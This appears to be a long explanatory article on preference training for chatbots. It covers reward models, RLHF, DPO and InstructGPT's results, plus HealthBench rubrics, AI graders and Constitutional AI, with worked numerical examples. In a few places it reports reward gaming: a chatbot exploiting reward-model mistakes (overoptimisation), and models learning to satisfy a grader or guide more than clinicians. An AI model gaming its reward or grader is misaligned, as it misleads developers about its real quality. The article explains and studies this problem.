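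On this evidence, simulated users are good enough to teach a chatbot what to ask about an image, but they don't reliably predict how many questions people will answer. A company would need real conversations to estimate that. Answering was also unusually easy in this study because participants could look at the picture they were describing. By contrast, a parent may not know a child's exact weight, and someone choosing a film may not know what they want until they see a few suggestions.

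## Turning reviewers' judgements into model behaviour

When a reviewer prefers the reply that asks the boy's age, the only immediate result is one more comparison in a dataset. Developers have two main ways to use these comparisons to teach a chatbot to ask such questions. In RLHF, they train a reward model on the comparisons, then train the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), they train the chatbot directly on the comparisons. Both usually start from a model that has already learned from demonstrations.

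In the formulas below, x is the prompt and y is an answer. The model in training gives y the probability π(y | x) given x, and a fixed copy of the starting model gives it the probability π₀(y | x). All logarithms are natural.

### Imitating demonstrations

A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If y₁ to y_T are the tokens of a reviewer's demonstration, supervised fine-tuning reduces this loss:

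loss = −[log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T−1)]

Suppose the demonstration for the fever question begins "How old is he?" If the model gives "How" a probability of 0.05, that token adds 3.0 to the loss. After training raises the probability to 0.4, the token adds 0.9.

A lower loss means the model is better at predicting reviewers' exact words, but it doesn't always mean better answers. Ouyang and colleagues trained the model for 16 passes through the demonstrations. Its loss on demonstrations held back from training showed that it was overfitting after the first pass, which is where developers often stop. But further passes improved both reviewers' ratings and the reward model's scores, so the researchers used the reward model's scores to choose the final version.

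Fine-tuning also prepares the model for reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, notes that it "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes". The guide describes a model that was supposed to learn to use a search tool. Before fine-tuning, all its queries were malformed and failed in the same way, so they all earned the same reward and the model had nothing to learn from. Similarly, a chatbot that never asks parents a question can't earn a reward for asking one.

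### From choices to scores

To build a reward model, developers often take the fine-tuned language model and replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number, r(x, y). Let r_A and r_B be its scores for replies A and B to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, converts these scores into a probability:

P(B beats A) = σ(r_B − r_A), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

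The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If the reviewer chose B, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to that choice:

loss = −log σ(r_B − r_A)

In the earlier fever example, response A gave instructions for an adult and response B asked the boy's age. Suppose the reward model gives B a score of 1.2 and A a score of 0.2. The difference is 1.0, so the model predicts a 0.73 probability that the reviewer will choose B. The loss is 0.31 if the reviewer chooses B and 1.31 if the reviewer chooses A, and training changes the scores more when the loss is larger.

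When a reviewer ranks K answers, the developer gets K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Four answers give six. If the order is B, C, A, D and the reward model's scores are 1.2, 0.7, 0.2 and −0.5, the losses are:

| Pair, with the preferred reply first | Difference in score | Predicted probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| B and A | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| B and D | 1.7 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
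| C and A | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| C and D | 1.2 | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| A and D | 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

The average loss is 0.35. The reward model already ranks all six pairs correctly, but training would still push the scores further apart.

The ranking page for InstructGPT encouraged reviewers to mark answers of similar quality as ties, but the researchers dropped ties from the reward model's training data. The model therefore had no examples of two answers that a reviewer considered equally good.

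The predicted choices depend only on the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding the same amount to each of those scores leaves the predictions unchanged. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would fit the reviewer's choice just as well as 1.2 and 0.2. A high score therefore doesn't mean that an answer is good enough. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that reviewers' own demonstrations averaged zero, which provided a rough reference point.

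Reward models also overfit quickly. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on each comparison only once, because further passes clearly made its predictions on new comparisons worse. *RLBFF* (2025) also uses a single pass to train a Bradley–Terry model on human preferences from HelpSteer3, an NVIDIA dataset. A larger reward model isn't always better. Ouyang and colleagues used one with 6 billion parameters for every size of InstructGPT, partly because training was less stable with 175 billion.

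### How a choice affects other questions

A reward model has to score answers to prompts that no reviewer has seen. It represents each prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, or features, and its last layer multiplies these by weights and adds up the results to get a score. Training on a reviewer's comparison of answers about fever changes weights that also affect the scores of answers about coughs.

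An invented reward model with only two features shows how this works. The first feature, a, is 1 if the reply asks for a missing fact and 0 if it doesn't. The second, l, is 0 for a short reply, 1 for a medium one and 2 for a long one. The score is w_a × a + w_l × l, and both weights start at zero. After each comparison, training changes each weight by

learning rate × (1 − P) × (feature of the preferred reply − feature of the rejected reply)

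where P is the probability that the reward model gave to the reviewer's choice. With a learning rate of 1, two comparisons have this effect:

| Reviewer's choice | P before training | Change in w_a | Change in w_l | New w_a and w_l |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (asks, medium) over A (doesn't ask, short) | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| B (asks, medium) over C (doesn't ask, long) | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 and 0 |

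After the first comparison, the reward model credits the question and the extra length equally, because B had both. The second comparison separates their effects. If another parent then writes "What can I give my daughter for a cough?", a short reply that asks her age will score 1.0 and a long reply that doesn't ask will score 0, even though no reviewer has judged a reply about coughs.

A real reward model has thousands of unlabelled features, and training changes the features as well as the weights, so developers can't simply look up what it has learned. It might detect that a reply asks the user a question, but not whether the user's answer would make any difference. It would then favour needless questions, even in reply to "Who built the Statue of Liberty?", unless reviewers had rejected enough of them. InstructGPT's excessive hedging may be a similar mistake.

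The effects of reviewers' judgements can extend to requests unlike most of those in the training data, though not evenly. InstructGPT learned to follow instructions in languages that made up a tiny part of its training data, but it was less reliable at replying in the same language and often answered in English.

### What the reward model never sees

The training record for a comparison contains the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer, but not the user's intent or the reviewer's guess at it. The standard loss doesn't use the sentence Project Lily's reviewers write about what the user wanted. A developer could add that sentence to the prompt during training, but the chatbot wouldn't have it when a real parent asked the question.

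The same split among reviewers can have different causes. Suppose 73% of reviewers choose B over A. Perhaps 73% pictured a child and the rest pictured an adult son, or perhaps everyone pictured a child but 27% didn't know that the dose depends on age. The first case calls for a reply that works for both readings, and the second calls for better-informed reviewers. The score difference that best fits the data is 1.0 in both cases, so the reward model can't distinguish disagreement about the question from disagreement about the answer.

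If two parents type the same words, a reward model gives a reply the same score for both, whatever their sons' ages. That score is in effect an average over the people reviewers imagined, who may differ from those who send the message. The model can learn to score replies to the two parents differently only if something in the conversation, such as an earlier mention of a newborn, distinguishes them.

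### Training the chatbot to score well

In the reinforcement learning stage, the developer trains the chatbot to write answers for which this quantity is as high as possible on average:

r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

The first term is the reward. The logarithm measures how much more probable the answer has become since the start of the stage, and β sets the size of the penalty for that change. The logarithm's average over the chatbot's own answers is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

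InstructGPT used a β of 0.02. Suppose one answer has a reward of 1.2 and a log-probability ratio of 10. Its net value is 1.2 − 0.02 × 10 = 1.0. Another has a reward of 1.4 but a log-probability ratio of 30, so its net value is only 0.8. The first answer has the higher net value despite its lower reward. These ratios cover the whole answer. If both answers are 100 tokens long, the average token has become about 1.1 times as probable in the first and 1.35 times as probable in the second.

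Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps answers close to those the reward model learned from and stops the chatbot from giving one high-scoring answer every time. Without it, a chatbot can exploit the reward model's mistakes, a problem known as overoptimisation. Ouyang and colleagues tried a range of values for β and found that reviewers gave poor ratings to models trained with 0 or 2, while the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. *RLBFF* reports experiments with 0.01 and 0.05. The right value depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

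InstructGPT learned through an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In each round:

1. The model wrote answers to 512 prompts from customers.
2. The reward model scored each answer, and the penalty reduced the score.
3. Another model, the value model, estimated the score to expect.
4. PPO made answers that beat the estimate more probable and the others less probable, while limiting the size of each change.

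If the value model predicted 0.9 in the example above, training would make the answer worth 1.0 more probable and the one worth 0.8 less probable. Over the whole stage, the language model wrote about 256,000 answers, roughly eight for each prompt.

Each trial ended after one answer, so InstructGPT couldn't earn more for the better advice that asking the boy's age would have made possible.

This stage can also turn a modest preference into a very strong habit. With the reward and penalty above, the best possible model would give each answer the probability

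π_best(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is a number that makes the probabilities of all answers to the prompt add up to 1. Suppose A and B start out equally probable and B scores 1.0 more. If β were 1, the model would choose B over A 73% of the time, exactly matching the reviewers. With β = 0.02, the odds in favour of B would be e^50 to 1, so A would practically disappear. Real training only approaches this result, but it moves in that direction. If 27% of reviewers preferred A because they pictured an adult son, the finished chatbot may hardly ever give the reply that suits him.

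### Skipping the reward model

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computing and is hard to get right. For the largest InstructGPT model, it took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 4.9 for supervised fine-tuning (one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day). It also needs four models: the chatbot, the fixed copy, the reward model and the value model. DPO needs only the first two, and the chatbot doesn't have to write new answers during training.

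Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO by rearranging the formula for the best possible model, so that it gives the reward in terms of the model's probabilities:

r(x, y) = β log[π_best(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) would be very hard to calculate, because it covers every possible answer. But it is the same for A and B, so it cancels out when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the DPO loss for a pair in which the reviewer preferred B:

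loss = −log σ(β log[π(B | x) / π₀(B | x)] − β log[π(A | x) / π₀(A | x)])

This is the reward model's loss with the score replaced by β times the log ratio. Training the chatbot to predict reviewers' choices therefore also changes how it answers.

Take β = 0.1, and suppose the starting model gives B a log probability of −80 and A one of −60. Suppose a training step then moves them to −78 and −63:

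| | Before the step | After the step |
|---|---|---|
| Log ratio for B | 0 | −78 − (−80) = 2 |
| Log ratio for A | 0 | −63 − (−60) = −3 |
| β × the difference | 0 | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 |
| Predicted probability of choosing B | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Loss | 0.69 | 0.47 |

The strength of the next push depends on how wrong the prediction still is, so it falls from 0.50 to 0.38. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

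B remains less probable than A after the step, because DPO's loss depends only on changes from the starting model. The loss would have fallen by the same amount if B had dropped to −81 and A to −66. Both replies the reviewer read would then have become less probable, and some other reply that nobody had compared with them would have become more probable. The fixed copy and β discourage large changes, but the loss doesn't directly measure what else the chatbot might write.

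### Choosing between RLHF and DPO

In the first tests, DPO did at least as well as PPO. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the results with summaries written by people. DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. When people compared the two directly, they preferred DPO's 58% of the time. DPO also did better on news articles, which neither model had trained on. It won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries, while PPO won 26%.

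The evidence on conversation was weaker. The researchers tested a publicly available PPO model but couldn't get it to do better than a base model that had only been pretrained, so they compared DPO with a system that wrote 128 replies and kept the one with the highest reward, which they treated as a rough substitute for PPO. DPO did about as well and took much less computation to run.

Later work is less favourable to DPO. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as more stable to train than PPO but more likely to favour long answers and to overfit when the data contain mistakes. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), DPO can perform worse when the chatbot's answers differ from those in the preference data. In that review's test on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with GPT-4 as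 the judge, the PPO model did better than the DPO model.

These weaknesses come partly from using a fixed set of pairs. Training might lead the chatbot to open every reply about a sick child with a long apology. If none of the reviewed replies did this, DPO has no comparison that would discourage it. In RLHF, the reward model scores new replies as the chatbot writes them and may give these low scores, although it can also score unfamiliar replies incorrectly.

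Developers can combine the two methods. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a version in which the developer first trains a separate preference model on human choices. The chatbot writes several replies to each prompt, the preference model picks the best and worst, and DPO trains the chatbot on that pair. The chatbot then writes new replies and the process repeats. The separate model's judgements of such replies were more accurate than the preferences implied by a DPO-trained chatbot's own probabilities.

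No method is best overall in theory either. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that RLHF, ordinary DPO and DPO with fresh answers can each perform best, depending on what the reward model and the chatbot are unable to represent. It also constructs a case in which the true reward depends on only a few features, and RLHF needs far fewer comparisons than DPO to learn it. If good replies to medical questions depended mainly on one or two things, such as taking age into account, that would favour RLHF, but the proof doesn't establish that real preferences are so simple.

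DPO is the natural first choice for a small team with a fixed dataset and limited computing power. RLHF, or DPO with fresh answers, makes more sense when a developer has the resources for repeated rounds and expects the chatbot's replies to become very different from those people have judged. RLHF can also use prompts that no reviewer has labelled.

### What InstructGPT's results show

InstructGPT is obsolete as a product, but the 2022 paper remains the fullest public record of these stages in a general-purpose assistant. The three stages used different prompts and different amounts of human work:

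| Stage | Training prompts | What reviewers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 13,000 | An answer to each prompt |
| Reward model | About 33,000 | A ranking of several answers to each prompt |
| Reinforcement learning | About 31,000 | Nothing, because the reward model scored the answers |

Reviewers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to GPT-3, which is the same size, 85 ± 3% of the time. They preferred it 71 ± 4% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of how to respond. Part of InstructGPT's advantage was therefore that it treated the user's text as a request, which GPT-3 could also do when given a few examples. Reviewers also preferred InstructGPT to a model trained only on demonstrations about 73% of the time, so learning from comparisons improved the model beyond what imitation alone had achieved.

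Made-up content appeared in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's on tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the supplied text. This improvement may not extend to questions like the parent's, because reviewers can't check a medicine dose against a supplied text as they can a summary.

On TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions, some about common myths, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. But when the largest model was prompted to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain, 82% of its answers were truthful and only 49% were also informative.

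InstructGPT still accepted false premises and hedged on simple questions. It also did worse on requests that combined several conditions, such as one for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France.

Reinforcement learning also damaged some of GPT-3's existing abilities. To limit this, Ouyang and colleagues mixed in more of the original word-prediction training, which recovered much of the loss. These are the scores of the largest models when the prompt included examples:

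| Test | GPT-3 | After reinforcement learning | With word prediction mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, questions about a passage | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reasoning about a passage | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

In tests on the smallest model, a stronger penalty for drifting did not restore the lost scores, even with β at 2, a hundred times the usual value.

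The results are encouraging but indirect evidence about how well the model reads intent. Reviewers found that InstructGPT attempted the right task more often than GPT-3 and was better at keeping to explicit limits, such as a maximum number of paragraphs. It had clearly become better at doing what reviewers thought the prompts asked for. But the researchers didn't ask the customers who had written the prompts whether the reviewers were right, so a model that shared the reviewers' misreading of a prompt would still score well.

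The headline figure is also a poor measure of performance on difficult cases. Reviewers marked the intent as unclear in 7.9% of the test prompts, so a model could lose the comparison on all of those and still win 85% overall. Because the comparison was with GPT-3, a win shows only that the model's answer was better than GPT-3's output, which might not have answered the question.

### Preference data in newer training

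Human preferences are no longer the only basis for reinforcement learning. When a program can check a result, for example by running code or comparing a number with the known solution, developers can reward correct answers directly. *What Broke & Why* places preference training after supervised fine-tuning but notes that developers often skip it for reasoning and agent tasks with checkable results, going straight from a model that already follows instructions to reinforcement learning. That model may already have learned from human preferences, so skipping the stage doesn't necessarily remove their influence.

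Published model reports don't always make the role of preference data clear. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, includes many pairwise comparisons used to test the models. In one, the same model answered 196 easy factual questions with two search methods. The method that let it act as an agent won 110 comparisons, a simpler retrieval method won 43, and 43 were ties. These results show that developers still compare answers in pairs, but not how much human preference data went into training.

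Checkable rewards don't help much with the fever question. A program could confirm that a reply contains the right dose for a ten-year-old, but it couldn't determine whether the child is ten, or whether the chatbot should have asked instead of guessing. A person still has to make that judgement, even if it is then applied to thousands of replies through a written rubric or an AI grader.

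## Domain experts, scoring rubrics and AI graders

A contractor can see that a reply to the fever question ignores the boy's age, but some mistakes are visible only to a professional. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis, or dangerously acidic blood, in the first four hours. A standard formula multiplies his base deficit of 40 by his weight and by 0.3, which comes to 780 milliequivalents. A careful layperson could look up the formula, check the arithmetic and give that answer full marks. The reference answer is about 150, because correcting the whole deficit quickly is risky.

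Omissions are even harder for a layperson to notice. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a test of Chinese medical models, sorts low-scoring answers by what went wrong. Some left out the signs that call for emergency care. Others gave a plausible-sounding but generic treatment plan, without specifying what to do first or how to adapt it to the patient.

Companies hire domain experts to catch such faults. But experts are expensive, and there are far too many answers for them to read. One solution is to have the experts list what a good answer to a particular question must contain, and let a model check each answer against the list.

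### How HealthBench works

OpenAI did this on a large scale for HealthBench, a public test of medical answers that it released in May 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped build it. The test contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria. The conversations imitate those of patients and health workers. Models generated some, and others came from people trying to make a model fail.

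Each conversation has its own rubric. Physicians wrote the criteria and decided how much each one counts, according to HLTH (2025), a health-technology events company. A criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) quote one criterion that gives 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and another that takes off 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose. They used HealthBench to test Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. In the rubrics they used, the median question had 12 criteria, and about 30% of all criteria described something to avoid.

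An AI grader, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. The score is then:

score = points for all the criteria met, including negative ones ÷ total of the positive points available

One of HealthBench's seven themes, context seeking, tests whether a model notices that a question is incomplete and asks for what is missing. Agnoli and colleagues classed this theme as low risk because a poor answer is usually generic or badly suited to the person rather than immediately dangerous. The fever question is an exception, since a generic answer could put a baby at risk.

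### A rubric for the fever question

A physician might write this rubric for "What should I give my son for a fever?" The criteria and points are invented:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Says that the dose depends on age, or asks the boy's age | +5 |
| Names warning signs that call for a doctor | +3 |
| Uses plain language | +2 |
| Gives an adult dose | −6 |

The positive points add up to 10. An answer that asks the boy's age in plain language but names no warning signs scores (5 + 2) ÷ 10, or 7/10. An answer that meets all four criteria, including the one that subtracts points, scores (5 + 3 + 2 − 6) ÷ 10, or 4/10.

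The rubric can also score the four invented replies from Project Lily's procedure:

| Reply | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A: adult instructions | 2 − 6 | −4/10 |
| B: general advice and a question | 5 + 3 + 2 | 10/10 |
| C: long lecture | 5 | 5/10 |
| D: refusal | 2 | 2/10 |

The rubric ranks D above A, the reverse of the reviewer's ranking in the earlier example. The physician determined this order by choosing −6, so nobody has to compare the two replies again.

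The points may have effects that the physician did not intend. An answer that meets all four criteria scores higher than the refusal, even though a parent might follow the adult dose and ignore the rest. The penalty would have to be at least 9 points to put that answer below D. The wording of the criteria also affects scores. B gives only one warning, that a young baby with a fever needs a doctor, and if the grader decides that this does not count as "warning signs", B drops to 7/10.

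A rubric also fixes one reading of the question. If the parent was asking about a thirty-year-old son, this rubric takes six points from the reply that would have helped. A physician who misreads a question while writing a rubric does more damage than a contractor who misreads one, because the mistake distorts the score of every answer the grader checks rather than the judgements on a single task.

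### Whether the grader agrees with physicians

OpenAI tested the grader against physicians' judgements of whether answers met particular criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses these data, which contain 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians.

The measure of agreement is macro-F1, the average of one F1 score for "met" and another for "not met". This prevents a grader from scoring well by always giving the more common verdict. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with 77% of their judgements, but its macro-F1 would be only about 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. When Agnoli and colleagues repeated the test on 3,000 examples, GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the physicians, and the physicians scored 0.681 against one another.

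Physicians disagreed with each other about 22.5% of the cases, so matching them is a lower standard than it might seem. The test also covers only 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations. Tens of thousands of other criteria, each written for a single conversation, are more concrete and so may be easier to grade, but the test doesn't show whether they are.

Borgohain and Mariathas then looked for the causes of the disagreement. Some physicians were stricter than others, but this explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. What the question left out mattered more:

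| Type of uncertainty in the question | Cases on which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed most often about context seeking, in 30.0% of cases. They disagreed no more than usual on open medical questions, but they could not tell from their medical training what an incomplete question meant or how an answer should deal with it. Hiring a paediatrician to judge replies to the fever question would remove errors about doses but might not settle whether a reply should first ask the boy's age.

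Missing context still explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Most cases had two graders, and no physician judged the same case twice, so some of the remaining disagreement may come from individual physicians grading inconsistently.

### What current scores show

These are recent scores from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which the company corrected on 22 September after finding a fault in its tests of Astra:

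| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

OpenAI adjusted all of these scores for length, because a long answer has more chances to meet positive criteria and a model can raise its score by including more material. On HealthBench, an answer loses 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and one under 2,000 gains points at the same rate. This adjustment puts Astra ahead of GPT-5.5. Without it, GPT-5.5 scores 58.4 and Astra 56.9, but GPT-5.5's answers are about a third longer.

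OpenAI believes HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the best models, beyond which better answers no longer reliably earn higher scores. OpenAI recommends HealthBench Professional, which covers tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT. *HealthBench Professional* describes a stricter process in which three or more physicians write and revise each rubric over three phases.

On that test, physicians' answers scored 43.7, GPT-5.4's scored 48.1, and those from the same model inside ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Under a rubric, an answer earns points for what it mentions, and a busy doctor may leave out what a colleague would take for granted, so the scores don't show that the model would treat patients better.

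OpenAI has also compared answers without a rubric. For *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians wrote answers with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 answers from people and models. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above the physicians' and found that the model failed to ask for needed context less often than the physicians did. OpenAI ran this comparison itself, on a model that physicians' feedback had already helped shape.

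HealthBench measures models and does not train them. OpenAI says that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 sample answers, and that their feedback becomes rubrics that researchers use to measure progress. It also says the feedback "informs how ChatGPT responds". This could mean that OpenAI uses rubric scores as a training reward, or only that researchers use them to find weaknesses. Gunjal and colleagues have used HealthBench's rubrics as a training reward, so training on rubric scores is at least practical.

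### What mental-health clinicians wrote and rated

In conversations about mental health, a reply can be wrong without containing a false statement. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. A contractor might reward a reply that returns the affection, while a clinician would be more likely to wonder whether the chatbot is replacing the user's friends. OpenAI wants the chatbot to thank the user, say that it should add to human relationships and not replace them, and ask what makes these conversations feel easier.

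OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners, from a network of nearly 300 that the company had built, helped with such conversations. Some wrote ideal replies or analysed the chatbot's replies, and others rated replies for safety or advised on OpenAI's approach. The company also wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies in these conversations and checked its definitions with outside experts. It used the guides to train and evaluate the model.

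OpenAI reported large improvements after an update to GPT-5 in October 2025:

| Subject | Estimated fall in undesired replies to users | Fall according to clinicians | Desired replies in automated tests, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% and 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | About 80% | 42% | 50% and 97% |

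The columns measure different changes. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model, on about 1,800 replies to difficult conversations. The automated tests compared it with the previous version of GPT-5. The estimates for ordinary use also use an earlier version of GPT-5 as the baseline, but the self-harm estimate includes the effect of other safeguards that OpenAI introduced alongside the model.

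Even so, the automated tests appear to overstate the improvement. In the tests on psychosis and mania, undesired replies fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%, while clinicians saw a reduction of 39%. The different starting points may explain much of the gap. OpenAI also used the same guides to train the model and design the tests, so the model may have learned to satisfy the guides more fully than it satisfied the clinicians.

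The clinicians reached the same verdict 71% to 77% of the time. If each had called half the replies undesired, they would have agreed 50% of the time by chance, and Cohen's kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. OpenAI calls the agreement "fair". Averaging several clinicians' verdicts can still show that one model is better than another, but a single clinician's verdict on one reply is an uncertain label to train on.

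OpenAI defined the desired behaviour, chose the conversations, ran the tests and published the results. The clinicians' ratings are a partial check, since they showed smaller improvements than the company's headline range of 65% to 80%. But nobody outside the company measured the change, and none of the figures measure whether users were better off.

### Feedback from written principles

A developer can also give a model general written principles and have it judge the answers itself, without an expert's rubric for each question.

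Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic developed an early version in *Constitutional AI* (2022). The researchers wrote a short list of principles, such as choosing the less harmful reply. The model then:

1. answered a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply;
2. criticised its own answer according to one of the principles;
3. rewrote the answer.

The researchers fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers. A model then compared pairs of new answers and chose the one that better followed a principle. These choices replaced human judgements about harm, but people still compared answers for helpfulness. The researchers trained a preference model on both sets of comparisons and used its scores as the reward. This kind of training became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

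The method needs very little human labelling for harm, and anyone can read the principles. But it relies on what the model has already learned. If a model hasn't learned that a fever in a young baby can be serious, a principle about avoiding harm won't lead it to flag an answer that omits the warning. A physician's rubric includes that fact, but someone has to write a new rubric for each question.

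### Training on rubric scores

Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI tested whether rubrics could supply the reward directly. They collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions with reference answers. Because they had few expert-written rubrics, they had OpenAI's models write one for each question from its reference answer. The bicarbonate rubric, for example, gives five points for using the formula correctly and five for recommending about 150 milliequivalents.

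They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. It wrote 16 answers to each question, GPT-4o-mini graded them against the rubric, and the grades served as the reward. In one version, the grader checked each criterion separately and a program added up the weights. In another, the grader read the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10, which worked better overall. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise, did worse than rubrics written for each question.

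The best version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than a model whose grader scored answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the gain was up to 7%. GPT-4o-mini graded the HealthBench answers in both training and testing, so some of the HealthBench gain could come from the model learning which answers this grader scores highly. The GPQA gain is smaller but more convincing because each question has a known answer.

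A further experiment used about 3,500 HealthBench questions for training and 1,000 others for testing. It compared several ways of using expert knowledge:

| What the model learned from | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating experts' answers | 20.4% |
| A grader's score with no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| A grader's comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
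| Rubrics written by physicians | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubrics, based on reference answers | 35.9% |

Training with the physicians' rubrics produced a much better score than training the model to imitate experts' answers, perhaps partly because the test itself uses rubrics. But a rubric also lets the model try many answers and learn which contain what an expert wanted, while a demonstration shows only one answer. At 16 answers per question, one pass through the 3,500 questions needs 56,000 grades, all based on criteria that physicians wrote once.

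AI-written rubrics did about as well as physicians' rubrics, but only when the model writing them had a reference answer to work from. Rubrics written without one beat a simple comparison with the reference by 0.3 percentage points. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method "significantly surpasses" that comparison, which is hard to reconcile with such a small gap. An AI model can turn an expert's answer into a checklist, but the experiment gives little reason to think it can replace the expert's knowledge.

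In a separate test, removing the labels that marked criteria as essential or optional did not lower the score (38.8% without them and 37.2% with them). Removing the criteria for common mistakes made no difference either. The researchers suggest that AI models are poor at predicting which mistakes matter, because this often takes human intuition and professional knowledge.

The wording of those criteria may also be part of the problem. In the version that added up weights, meeting such a criterion earned points, so each one had to describe an answer that avoids a mistake. But the published bicarbonate rubric includes "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection". A grader that took this literally would reward an answer for leaving out the warning.

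Later work has made the reward more detailed. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the grader also records which step of the model's reasoning met each criterion, so that training can reward the useful steps. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes researchers who combined rubrics for open questions with automatic checks for questions that have one correct answer, and got better results than with either alone. Other researchers wrote rubrics that penalise faulty reasoning in mathematics even when the final answer is right.

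### Whether AI graders can replace reviewers

The evidence for AI graders comes from studies in which they agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. In law, *LexRubric* (2026) compared Qwen3.6-27B with three legal experts who scored the same answers against the same rubrics. They agreed on 79.4% of criteria on average, with a kappa of 0.59. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards* reports 89.3% agreement and a kappa of 0.76 on 664 criteria, although the human graders were two of the paper's authors.

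Other results are much less favourable. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) tested several AI graders on JudgmentBench, a set of mostly high-risk tasks. Agreement with the human reference labels was only 60.4%. The graders were also too lenient, marking between 55.6% and 62.9% of criteria as met, while people marked 47.1%. In training, this leniency would reward a model for things it had not done. For example, the model would get credit for warning the parent when it had only hinted that fevers can be serious.

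Keeping only the criteria on which the AI graders agreed with each other raised their agreement with people to 74.3%. But this shortens the rubric and may remove criteria that are important but hard to grade. In the fever rubric, the graders would probably agree on whether an answer uses plain language, but they might disagree on whether one warning counts as "warning signs". Dropping the criterion about warning signs would make the scores more consistent but the advice less safe.

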